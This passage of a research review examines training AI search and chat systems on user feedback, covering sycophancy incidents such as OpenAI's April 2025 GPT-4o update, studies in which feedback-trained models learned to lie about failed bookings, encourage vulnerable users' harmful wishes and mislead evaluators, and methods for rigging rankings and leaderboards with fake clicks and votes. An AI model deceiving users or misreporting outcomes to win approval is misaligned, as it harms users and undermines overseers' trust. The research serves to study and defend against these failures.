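**WildReward.** Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), a team at Tsinghua University, got better results in *WildReward* by discarding most of the messages. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The negative and positive shares are far below Liu and colleagues' because Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback, and most of the neutral messages were new requests.

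To collect enough positive examples, they also counted follow-up questions that showed interest in the answer. This is a reasonable guess, though people also ask follow-up questions when an answer leaves something out. After excluding unclear messages, they had 186,000 examples, labeled from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

The reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training applies the thumbs-up loss to each estimate. An answer's score is 1 plus the sum of the estimates, so estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike scores from paired training, these scores can be compared across questions.

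The larger version of WildReward scored 69.7% on a test of choosing the factually correct answer when the wrong one has the more appealing style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another general test, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer language model than the conventional models used, so user feedback may not explain all of its lead on the first test.

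Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. While cleaning the data, Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the total. The smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases without the correction and 90.4% with it. But when a request was harmless, the correction reduced the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%. Deliberately false ratings might change a model's preferences as much as these 572 honest complaints did.

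**What model judges miss.** In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that feedback had looked useless partly because of how researchers evaluated it. Besides studying the real complaints described earlier, they ran a controlled test using a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. A language model planted errors in the answers, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. Other models then tried to repair the answers with different amounts of help.

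| Feedback the model received | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is roughly what a thumbs-down provides, and the last is a full written correction. A thumbs-down helped, but a correction helped about three times as much. The test makes feedback look more useful than it would be in practice, because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it, while real users are sometimes wrong.

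In 205 cases, the larger model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. A stronger model judging the corrected and uncorrected answers chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so there was little doubt about which answer was right. Revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, and the judge seemed to favor that. Models were also worse at judging errors they could not have fixed on their own, which suggests that users sometimes supply knowledge that neither the model writing the answer nor the model judging it has.

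### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. When GPT-4o-mini labeled messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, it matched Liu and colleagues' own labels only 55% of the time. A model trained on such labels learns from many messages that aren't feedback, and from praise for rule-breaking. Peng and colleagues used a more capable classifier and dropped the doubtful cases.

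The studies also differed in which answers they trained on. Liu and colleagues' KTO experiment used old answers, often written by other models, so the feedback might concern mistakes the new model would never make. Peng and colleagues used feedback to train a reward model, which then scored fresh answers that the new model wrote during training. Across six tests, this method raised a Llama 3.1 model's average score from 58.1 to 62.6. When they had the model write all its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6. They suspect that a fixed set of answers becomes less useful as the model changes.

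Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation that model judges undervalue feedback accounts for some of the rest. A judge without information about what the user wanted can easily pick the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's rewritten answers. For the LMSYS conversations, it picked the version informed by the user's complaint in 19% of cases when given only the original question, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

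The same explanation is less convincing for the drop in Vicuna's score, because GPT-4 graded the trained model's answers to new questions and no complaint was involved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they showed that feedback can repair the answer it refers to, but not that a model trained on it will answer another person's question better.

### Where feedback has made answers more correct

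Some experiments did measure correctness, and several found gains. The Llama model trained with WildReward improved from 83.6% to 87.9% on school maths problems and from 49.6% to 51.6% on harder ones. Any competent reward model might have produced most of this improvement. A conventional reward model, trained without the conversations used for WildReward, raised the school maths score to 86.7% and led to a higher score than WildReward on a test of general knowledge. WildReward's largest gains were on open-ended tests such as creative writing, which language models graded.

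The largest improvement came in Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2023), where people gave instructions to a software agent and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched it carry them out. Over thousands of interactions, the agent's accuracy in following instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points. The feedback was as simple as a thumbs-up, but users knew what they had asked for and could see whether the agent was doing it.

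Corrections can also help without retraining. The system in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022) stores feedback on its wrong answers and uses it when answering new questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set of new questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. It needed feedback only on the roughly 30% of training questions it had got wrong. Those could be identified because the questions had known answers, which most live searches lack.

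The evidence closest to search is more modest. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022), researchers deployed a system that retrieves answers to questions, collected feedback on the answers and trained a second model to reorder the candidates. Accuracy rose by 1.84 points. It also rose on questions about Canada, for which nobody had given feedback, so the model had learned more than which answers people had already approved.

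None of these experiments trained a system on ratings of long, cited answers and then checked whether its new answers were more accurate or better supported. Meta came closest in 2022 because its chatbots searched the web, but its crowdworkers judged whether a reply was satisfactory and did not have to verify it.

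## Incentives when approval becomes the target

Users' ratings contain some information about quality, but they also contain errors, partly because people like answers that agree with them. Training a model harder on the ratings reinforces those errors too. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In a mild example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users responded with hearts. In AI search, a model may similarly learn to give false answers that users approve of.

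### How optimisation selects for errors

Suppose a user asks whether a homemade spray will clear the weeds from their lawn by the weekend. The correct answer is that the spray will kill the grass too, and that a proper treatment takes a season. It scores 1 for accuracy but only 0.2 for approval, because nobody wants to hear it. A pleasing falsehood, that the spray works well, scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. The company gives accuracy a weight of w and approval the rest:

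correct answer: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.2

pleasing falsehood: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 0.9

The false answer scores higher whenever 0.7 × (1 − w) is greater than w, which happens when accuracy carries less than about 41% of the weight. A company that gave accuracy 40% of the weight could reasonably say it took accuracy seriously, but it would still be training its model to recommend the spray.

This assumes the company can measure accuracy perfectly. If its automatic fact-checker scores the falsehood 0.5 instead of 0, accuracy needs more than 58% of the weight.

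The weights determine which answer training favors, and stronger training makes the model give that answer more often. Suppose the model recommends the spray 10% of the time before training. The table uses the earlier formula for a fully trained model, where a lower β means stronger training.

| Weight on accuracy | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 12% | 43% | 83% |
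| 50% | 10% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |

The two rewards differ only in their weights, but stronger training makes the model much less accurate in the first row and more accurate in the second.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Under light training, a model agrees with users' false beliefs more often if the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction. Under strong training, the few highest-scoring answers matter most. A reward model that gives a few flattering answers exceptionally high scores can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if it scores flattery slightly lower on average, and a developer who compared only the averages would miss this.

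Training can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one, and it has little effect if the model almost never writes a falsehood. The effect is largest when the model is unsure. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update to all users over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday; the restoration took about a day.

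OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of the signals, but the spray example shows how this could happen, since adding approval to a total reduces the share of everything else in it.

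Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. OpenAI blames the combination of changes and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but calls this an early assessment. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users had liked. None of these accounts describes a test with only the thumbs signal removed, so its exact contribution remains unknown.

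The results of OpenAI's automatic tests before the launch looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small group of users liked the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were more likely to come back each day. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

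Users' approval had therefore been used both as a reward in training and as evidence for the launch. An A/B test that measures approval cannot detect whether a model has become too good at winning it.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and invite some users to try new versions early.

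The episode shows that adding users' ratings can help make a widely used model worse without the usual tests detecting it. However, it concerned general chat, and OpenAI published no figures on whether the model's factual accuracy had changed. The effect on cited search answers is less certain, because people seek validation less often when they look up facts such as train times.

### Training on simulated users

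Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from users who reward harmful answers. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users, which were also language models, in four kinds of situation. After each round, they treated the highest- and lowest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process.

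| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
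| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

The booking task is the closest to AI search. The user sees only what the model writes, so a failed booking looks the same as a successful one until they try to travel. Similarly, an AI search system that finds nothing on when to spray a lawn may get a thumbs-down if it admits this, and if it makes up a date, the user has no immediate way of knowing.

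Realistically, only some users in therapy-style conversations would reward bad advice, so the researchers varied the share who did. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice.

Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of bad advice. A model that treats all users alike can get at most 98% approval, by always giving good advice. To get the remaining 2%, it has to tell the two groups apart and give the second group bad advice. A company that looked only at the average rating would see this as a small improvement.

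Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before answering, the text almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, though such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

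The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations. The examples did improve the models' scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.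 The judge had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. A filter removes only what it detects, and training still rewards behaviour that falls just within the filter's limit.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble. They call the setup for the advice conversations unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. In the thumbs data from Claude, risky conversations received above-average approval, which suggests that some real users do.

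### Models that became more convincing

A simulated user might fall for tactics that a person would see through. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore used human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five native English speakers had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

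The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from votes on a public chatbot website and once with one that had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking code tend to write a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
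|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but their wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The faulty programs became harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

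Later work cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passages. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

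They repeated the experiment that used general votes, with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the same as guessing, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate answers in practice also lack information.

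The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, since a competent developer would give both models the text they need. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products because of training on user feedback.

In the flawed experiment, the reward model judged arguments about a passage it had never seen, and many users of AI search also judge answers without seeing the sources. Pew found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of searches with an AI Overview. A reward model trained on feedback from the other 99% would learn mostly from people who had not read the sources. The model writing the answer usually does have the retrieved passages, so it is more likely to be right than the model in the original experiment.

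### What operators gain from approval

A company could avoid much of this by giving accuracy more weight, but approval is cheaper to measure and more closely tied to revenue. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback costs nothing to collect, arrives continuously and can help a company increase use of its product. Having specialists check answers is slow and expensive. Publishers also stand to gain from answers that favour their pages, but the company decides what the system rewards.

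A subscription service's main concern is retention, meaning whether customers keep coming back and paying. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was controversial inside the company, but by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the Journal's report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem.

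Advertising creates a somewhat different incentive. A service that earns money each time someone sees or clicks on an advert benefits when people search more and stay longer. A short, correct answer that settles the question may earn the service less than one that leads to three more searches.

Engagement can also grow because the service is useful. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong argued that people return to ChatGPT when it is "useful enough to come back to", which is often true. However, OpenAI's experience later in 2025 shows that engagement and usefulness can conflict. In August, it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code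 Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

If managers repeatedly launch whichever version brings more people back, they will also select for any pleasing errors that help bring them back, even if nobody at the company wants false answers.

### What Baidu's A/B test measured

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports Baidu's A/B test of a deployed AI search system in which several language models plan searches and write an answer. The test compared this system with Baidu's existing web search on 1% of its traffic, and all four differences between the two were statistically significant.

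| Measure | Change with AI search |
|---|---|
| Query changes | −1.45% |
| Page views | +1.04% |
| Daily active users | +1.85% |
| Dwell time | +0.52% |

The test is good evidence that the new system increased engagement. The rise in daily users is especially hard to explain unless some people found the system worth returning to.

The other measures are more ambiguous. People change their query less often when an answer is right, but also when it is wrong and they believe it. Longer dwell time is just as hard to interpret. The live test did not measure accuracy or citation support, so the new system could have been either more or less reliable than the old one and still produced the same figures.

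Baidu also had professional annotators compare results from the two systems. For each type of query, Li and colleagues subtracted the new system's losses from its wins and divided by the number of comparisons. The result was 0% for simple queries, 5% for moderately complex ones and 13% for complex ones. Accuracy plausibly contributed to these gains. For example, the old system could not directly answer a query about whether Emperor Wu of Han or Caesar was older and by how many years. But the annotators judged which result was better overall, so their verdicts don't separate accuracy from completeness and convenience.

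The systems compared also differed in nearly every aspect of the search. The comparison cannot show whether learning from user feedback helped, because there was no version of the new system without that learning but otherwise identical.

### When users would notice

Companies can reasonably reply that unreliable answers will eventually lose them users, because people who follow bad advice will stop trusting the service and try a rival. There is some evidence for this. Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o almost immediately, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In December 2025, as rivals gained ground, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". According to Fortune (2025), he told staff that the company would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT. Competition can evidently make quality more urgent than advertising revenue, but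 a company under this pressure may define quality as whatever keeps people using its product.

For the reply to work, users have to discover the error, connect it to the answer and have somewhere better to go, all before the company makes its decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new version gives one more pleasing but wrong answer in every 100, and that users discover one in 20 of these errors and blame the service. Someone who asks three questions a day has about a 2% chance of discovering an error during a two-week A/B test. If a tenth of those who do then leave, the company loses 0.2% of its users during the test, which a gain as large as Baidu's 1.85% would easily hide. After a year, about 42% of users would have discovered an error and roughly 4% would have left, so the launch would have been a mistake even commercially.

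The result changes if the errors are harder to discover. If users notice only one in 1,000 errors, about 1% of users will find one within a year and 0.1% will leave. The company could then keep the version indefinitely and lose few users.

Which of these cases applies depends on how easily users can test an answer and trace a bad result back to it. A gardener, for example, may blame dead grass on the weather rather than on the advice they followed. People easily spotted the flattery in the April update because it was extreme and they remembered how the model had behaved the week before. The version OpenAI restored was milder, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman considered it too sycophantic as well. OpenAI kept it partly to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

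Some people act on a false belief and still don't discover the error. Sharma and colleagues examined about 50 conversations in which users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas with Claude's encouragement. Many users appeared to have acted on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. The sample includes only those conversations, so some users may have changed their minds later.

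OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would do little for such users unless they later discovered the error.

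## Manipulating rankings with false clicks and votes

The misleading feedback described so far was sincere, but some people have reasons to send false clicks and votes. For example, the seller of a homemade weed spray wants its page to come first when someone searches for help with a weedy lawn, while a competitor wants it to rank lower. Either can hire a click farm, a business that uses many accounts or devices to imitate ordinary users. One account rarely has much influence on a ranking, so an attacker's influence depends mostly on how many accounts they control.

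### Evidence of paid clicking

In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) cite two press reports about services that manipulate product rankings. In 2018, The Wall Street Journal described click farms whose fake users click on chosen products to make them look popular. In 2019, BuzzFeed reported that some Amazon sellers were paying "black hat" companies $10,000 a month to reach the top positions.

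These reports are good evidence that sellers pay for manipulation, but they don't show how well the fake clicks work. A company that sells rankings will take credit when a client's product rises, even if the cause was a price cut or a batch of fake reviews. Both reports are also about shopping sites. Website owners have a similar motive, since the court in the Google case found that user data is critical to web search, but neither report shows that paid clicks have raised a page in Google's results or put it into an AI-written answer.

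### Why false feedback can outlast the attack

Most research on false clicks concerns online learning to rank, where the system adjusts its ranking while people are using it. Such a system has to decide how long to keep testing an item that looks poor. A common method, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each item a score:

score = average click rate + 1.5 × √(log t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of searches so far, and n is the number of times the system has tested the item. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the system tests the item more, so new items get a chance and the system then drops those that do badly.

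An attacker can exploit the way the system drops items. Suppose false feedback has made a good page's click rate look 0.2 lower than the promoted page's. If the good page's record covers 500 tests, its bonus will not make up the difference until about the 7,000th search. If the record covers 1,000 tests, it will take until about the 53 millionth. Because the wait grows so steeply with the number of tests, an attacker who wants the effect to last for a billion searches instead of a million needs only about 50% more false feedback.

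False clicks on the attacker's own page wear off much faster. They make the system show that page more often, but real users ignore it, so its average falls again. A good page that false feedback has pushed down doesn't recover this way, because nobody sees it.

Golrezaei and colleagues use this asymmetry to prove that UCB can fail permanently. In their example, everyone who sees product one clicks on it, only half of those who see product two do, and customers look only at the product in first place. The fake users begin by clicking on nothing, which makes both products look bad. They then click only on product two. When they leave, UCB puts product two on top, and real customers click on it often enough to keep it there. UCB never ranks product one first again, so the platform loses an average of half a click on every later visit. The attack takes 4 × (log T)² fake visits, where T is the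 total number of visits, or about 760 fake visits in a million.

### Attacks on ranked lists

Two studies from 2023 extended this kind of attack to ranked lists. Both assume a powerful attacker who sees each user's clicks and can change them before they reach the ranking system. The attacker can get a chosen item shown in almost every search by altering relatively few clicks. As the number of searches grows, the fraction that omit the item and the average number of clicks altered per search both approach zero.

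*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that deletes whole clicks. Earlier attacks reduced an item's reward by any amount, which isn't possible when each search gives an item either one click or none. The new attack keeps each rival's average click rate below an estimate of the target's click rate. It updates that estimate only when deleting a single click is enough to bring the rival's average below the new one. Both the number of altered clicks and the number of searches without the target then grow only with log T. Another version needs more altered clicks but works even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the ranking system uses, provided that the algorithm rarely shows inferior items.

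They tested the attack in 100,000 simulated searches, using lists of eight from 16 artificial items and lists of ten from 100 films in the MovieLens ratings dataset. A crude attack that deleted clicks on everything except the target failed, even though it kept deleting more clicks as the number of searches grew. The new attack left clicks alone on the target and on enough randomly chosen items to fill the rest of the list. It was about as successful as a simpler attack that did the same, but it altered 50% fewer clicks with the artificial items and 40% fewer with the films.

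Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, tried to get a target item into first place rather than just onto the list. They attacked BatchRank and TopRank, two algorithms that compare items until the evidence looks conclusive and then stop. BatchRank, for example, splits its items into a better and a worse group and always places the better group higher after that. The attacker therefore needs to mislead it only while it is still comparing items, by recording a click on the target whenever it appears and deleting all clicks on other items.

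With 50 items and a million searches, the formula for attacking BatchRank requires interfering with about 11,000 searches, or 1.1%. With a billion searches, it requires interfering with about 17,000. In simulations with 50 items and lists of five, the target ranked first in almost every search for both algorithms.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attack in which malicious software, such as a browser extension, changes the list on the user's screen. The user's clicks are genuine, but the ranking system attributes them to the list it sent. This attack works against a wider range of algorithms but can be slower. In one simulation, TopRank accepted the target as the best item after about 500 searches, while BatchRank took about 60,000.

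### How realistic the assumptions are

An outsider cannot normally delete an honest person's click. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can, and they study one who can only add false records. This attacker has one extra freedom, because a fake user can respond to any item, not just the one the system chose to show.

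In a simulation, a UCB system chose among ten films, with click rates based on MovieLens ratings, while an attacker promoted the least popular one. With a million records, real and fake combined, the system chose that film 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same false records at random times, the system chose it only 0.02% of the time. Adding the records in batches of at most ten, which would look less suspicious, worked as well as adding them all at once.

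The attack therefore depends on timing, and the attacker has to know how often the system has tested each film. People outside a search company do not have that information.

Real search engines also differ from this simulated system in ways that should protect them. The simulated system chose one film at a time, updated after every response and treated every record as genuine. Search companies commonly retrain in batches, for example once a day, which gives them time to remove suspicious traffic and makes it harder for attackers to see the effect of their latest clicks.

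Honest users also keep providing evidence about lower-ranked pages. Suppose an attacker pushes down a new page with 1,000 fake visits, each recorded as a view without a click. Real users click on the page 30% of the time they see it, and 1% of searchers still see it. After a million searches, the page has 10,000 honest views and 3,000 clicks, so its recorded click rate has recovered to 27%. Zeng and colleagues note that when honest feedback keeps arriving in proportion to traffic, the attacker's effort may have to grow in proportion too. Lasting attacks that take little effort are therefore most plausible against pages that fall so far that nobody sees them.

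No one has published a test of these attacks on a working search engine, and none of the simulations included a filter for suspicious clicks. The simulations are so far better evidence of which designs are vulnerable than of how easily someone could manipulate Google.

### Rankings that tolerate fake users

A company that can't tell which users are fake can still limit their influence. F fake visits can change a product's average over n tests by at most F ÷ n. Fake-Aware Ranking, an algorithm by Golrezaei and colleagues, adds a margin of about this size to its uncertainty about each product. It places one product permanently above another only when the gap between their averages is too large for chance and fake users to explain.

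For example, if there are 100 fake visits and the system has tested two products 1,000 times each, the margin is 0.1 for each product, so click rates of 30% and 40% are too close to rank the products. After 10,000 tests of each, the margin is 0.01, and fake visits can no longer explain the gap.

Fake-Oblivious Ranking, by the same researchers, doesn't need the estimate of F that Fake-Aware Ranking requires. It builds on a 2018 method by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme for systems that choose one item at a time. Fake-Oblivious Ranking runs about 20 learners side by side and assigns each visitor to one of them at random, sending about half to the first learner, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. If 20,000 of two million visitors are fake, the fifteenth learner gets about 61 visitors, of whom probably no more than one is fake.

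Such a small sample is clean but contains little information, so the algorithm supplements it with a diluted share of the data from the busier learners. It also applies any conclusion from a learner with few visitors to the busier ones. If this produces a contradiction, it discards the busier learner.

Fake-Aware Ranking and Fake-Oblivious Ranking both have a guaranteed limit on regret, the number of real clicks the platform loses compared with a perfect ranking. The loss grows at most with F + log T under Fake-Aware Ranking and with F × log T under Fake-Oblivious Ranking. Under UCB, a few hundred fake visits can cause a loss that grows with every later visit.

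These expressions leave out large constants. For ten products and 20,000 fake visits, the full formula for Fake-Aware Ranking allows a loss of more than seven million clicks, so it guarantees nothing for a platform with two million visitors.

A simulation with those same numbers gave more encouraging results. Customers looked at the top four of the ten products, and the fake users, most of whom arrived early, tried to promote the sixth and seventh best. UCB put both in the top four and left them there. The two robust algorithms eventually found the right ranking, and Fake-Oblivious Ranking lost fewer clicks than the other even though it was not given the number of fake users.

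At first, however, UCB did better than either of them, because they were still gathering evidence. With this kind of protection, real users see worse rankings for longer, and good new pages rise more slowly.

### Rigging votes between models

Attackers can also target the public leaderboards that rank language models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, as they do on *Search Arena*. Companies have a reason to cheat because a high rank brings them publicity and customers.

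To rig the vote, an attacker has to know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that anonymity provides little protection, because simple statistics about the words in an answer could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy.

In their simulation, raising a model from second to first took 696 false votes, and raising another from fifth to first took 3,127. But Chatbot Arena picks models at random, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second to get the target model often enough. Limits on accounts and traffic make this much harder. Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the researchers and were adding logins and more bot checks. They said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

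Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the effort by using contests that do not involve the target model. A model's Bradley-Terry score depends on how strong its opponents are, so if the target has often beaten model C, false votes for C make those wins count for more. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Rigged votes could move one small model, Phi-3-small, up 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up only one.

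### Changing a ranking with honest votes

A supporter can also raise a model's rank without casting a false vote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied this with a public LMArena dataset of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. Besides false voting, they tested what happens when supporters choose prompts that suit their model or enter extra copies of models it tends to beat.

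Suppose a model wins 40% of its contests in English and 80% in Hungarian. After 1,000 contests in English, it has 400 wins. If its supporters then ask 500 questions in Hungarian and vote honestly, its total rises to 800 wins out of 1,500, or 53%. The leaderboard gives every vote the same weight, so the people who ask the most questions have the most influence on what it measures.

| Manipulation | Largest rise | Limit in the test |
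|---|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating the ranking each time | 20 places | 10,000 votes |
| False votes, following a simple rule | 15 places | 10,000 votes |
| Prompts that favour the model | 15 places | 10,000 prompts |
| Copies of another model | 15 places | 10 copies |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places | Both limits |

Ten thousand votes are about 10% of the dataset, but fewer than 2,000 false votes could still raise many models by two or three places, and as few as 500 favourable prompts could change a model's rank. Prompting in Hungarian moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and prompting in Croatian moved a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd.

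Some of these gains from language may be due to luck. The researchers chose each model's best language from about 40, including some with only 20 contests, and then added copies of those results. A model that happened to win most of 20 contests would not necessarily keep winning at that rate, and the researchers found that gains tended to be smaller when the chosen language had more contests. But they also found rises of up to 14 places when they used broader categories, such as maths and creative writing, so the general effect is probably real, even if the figures for particular languages are too high.

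The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its leaderboard for search models is much closer in size to the dataset in the study, and Fleisig and colleagues expect similar manipulation to be feasible there. They did not test the manipulation on a live leaderboard.

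### Remedies for leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering false votes with verified accounts and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. They also suggest stopping users from viewing many contests without voting, because an attacker could otherwise wait for the target model to appear. An attacker could still avoid detection by spreading the false votes across a group of people or mixing them with honest votes.

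Entering extra models works because the Bradley-Terry method behaves much like the Borda count, an election system that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Adding weak candidates can therefore increase a favourite's lead. Political scientists have documented effective manipulation in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count in some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses a version that gives much less weight to lower places.

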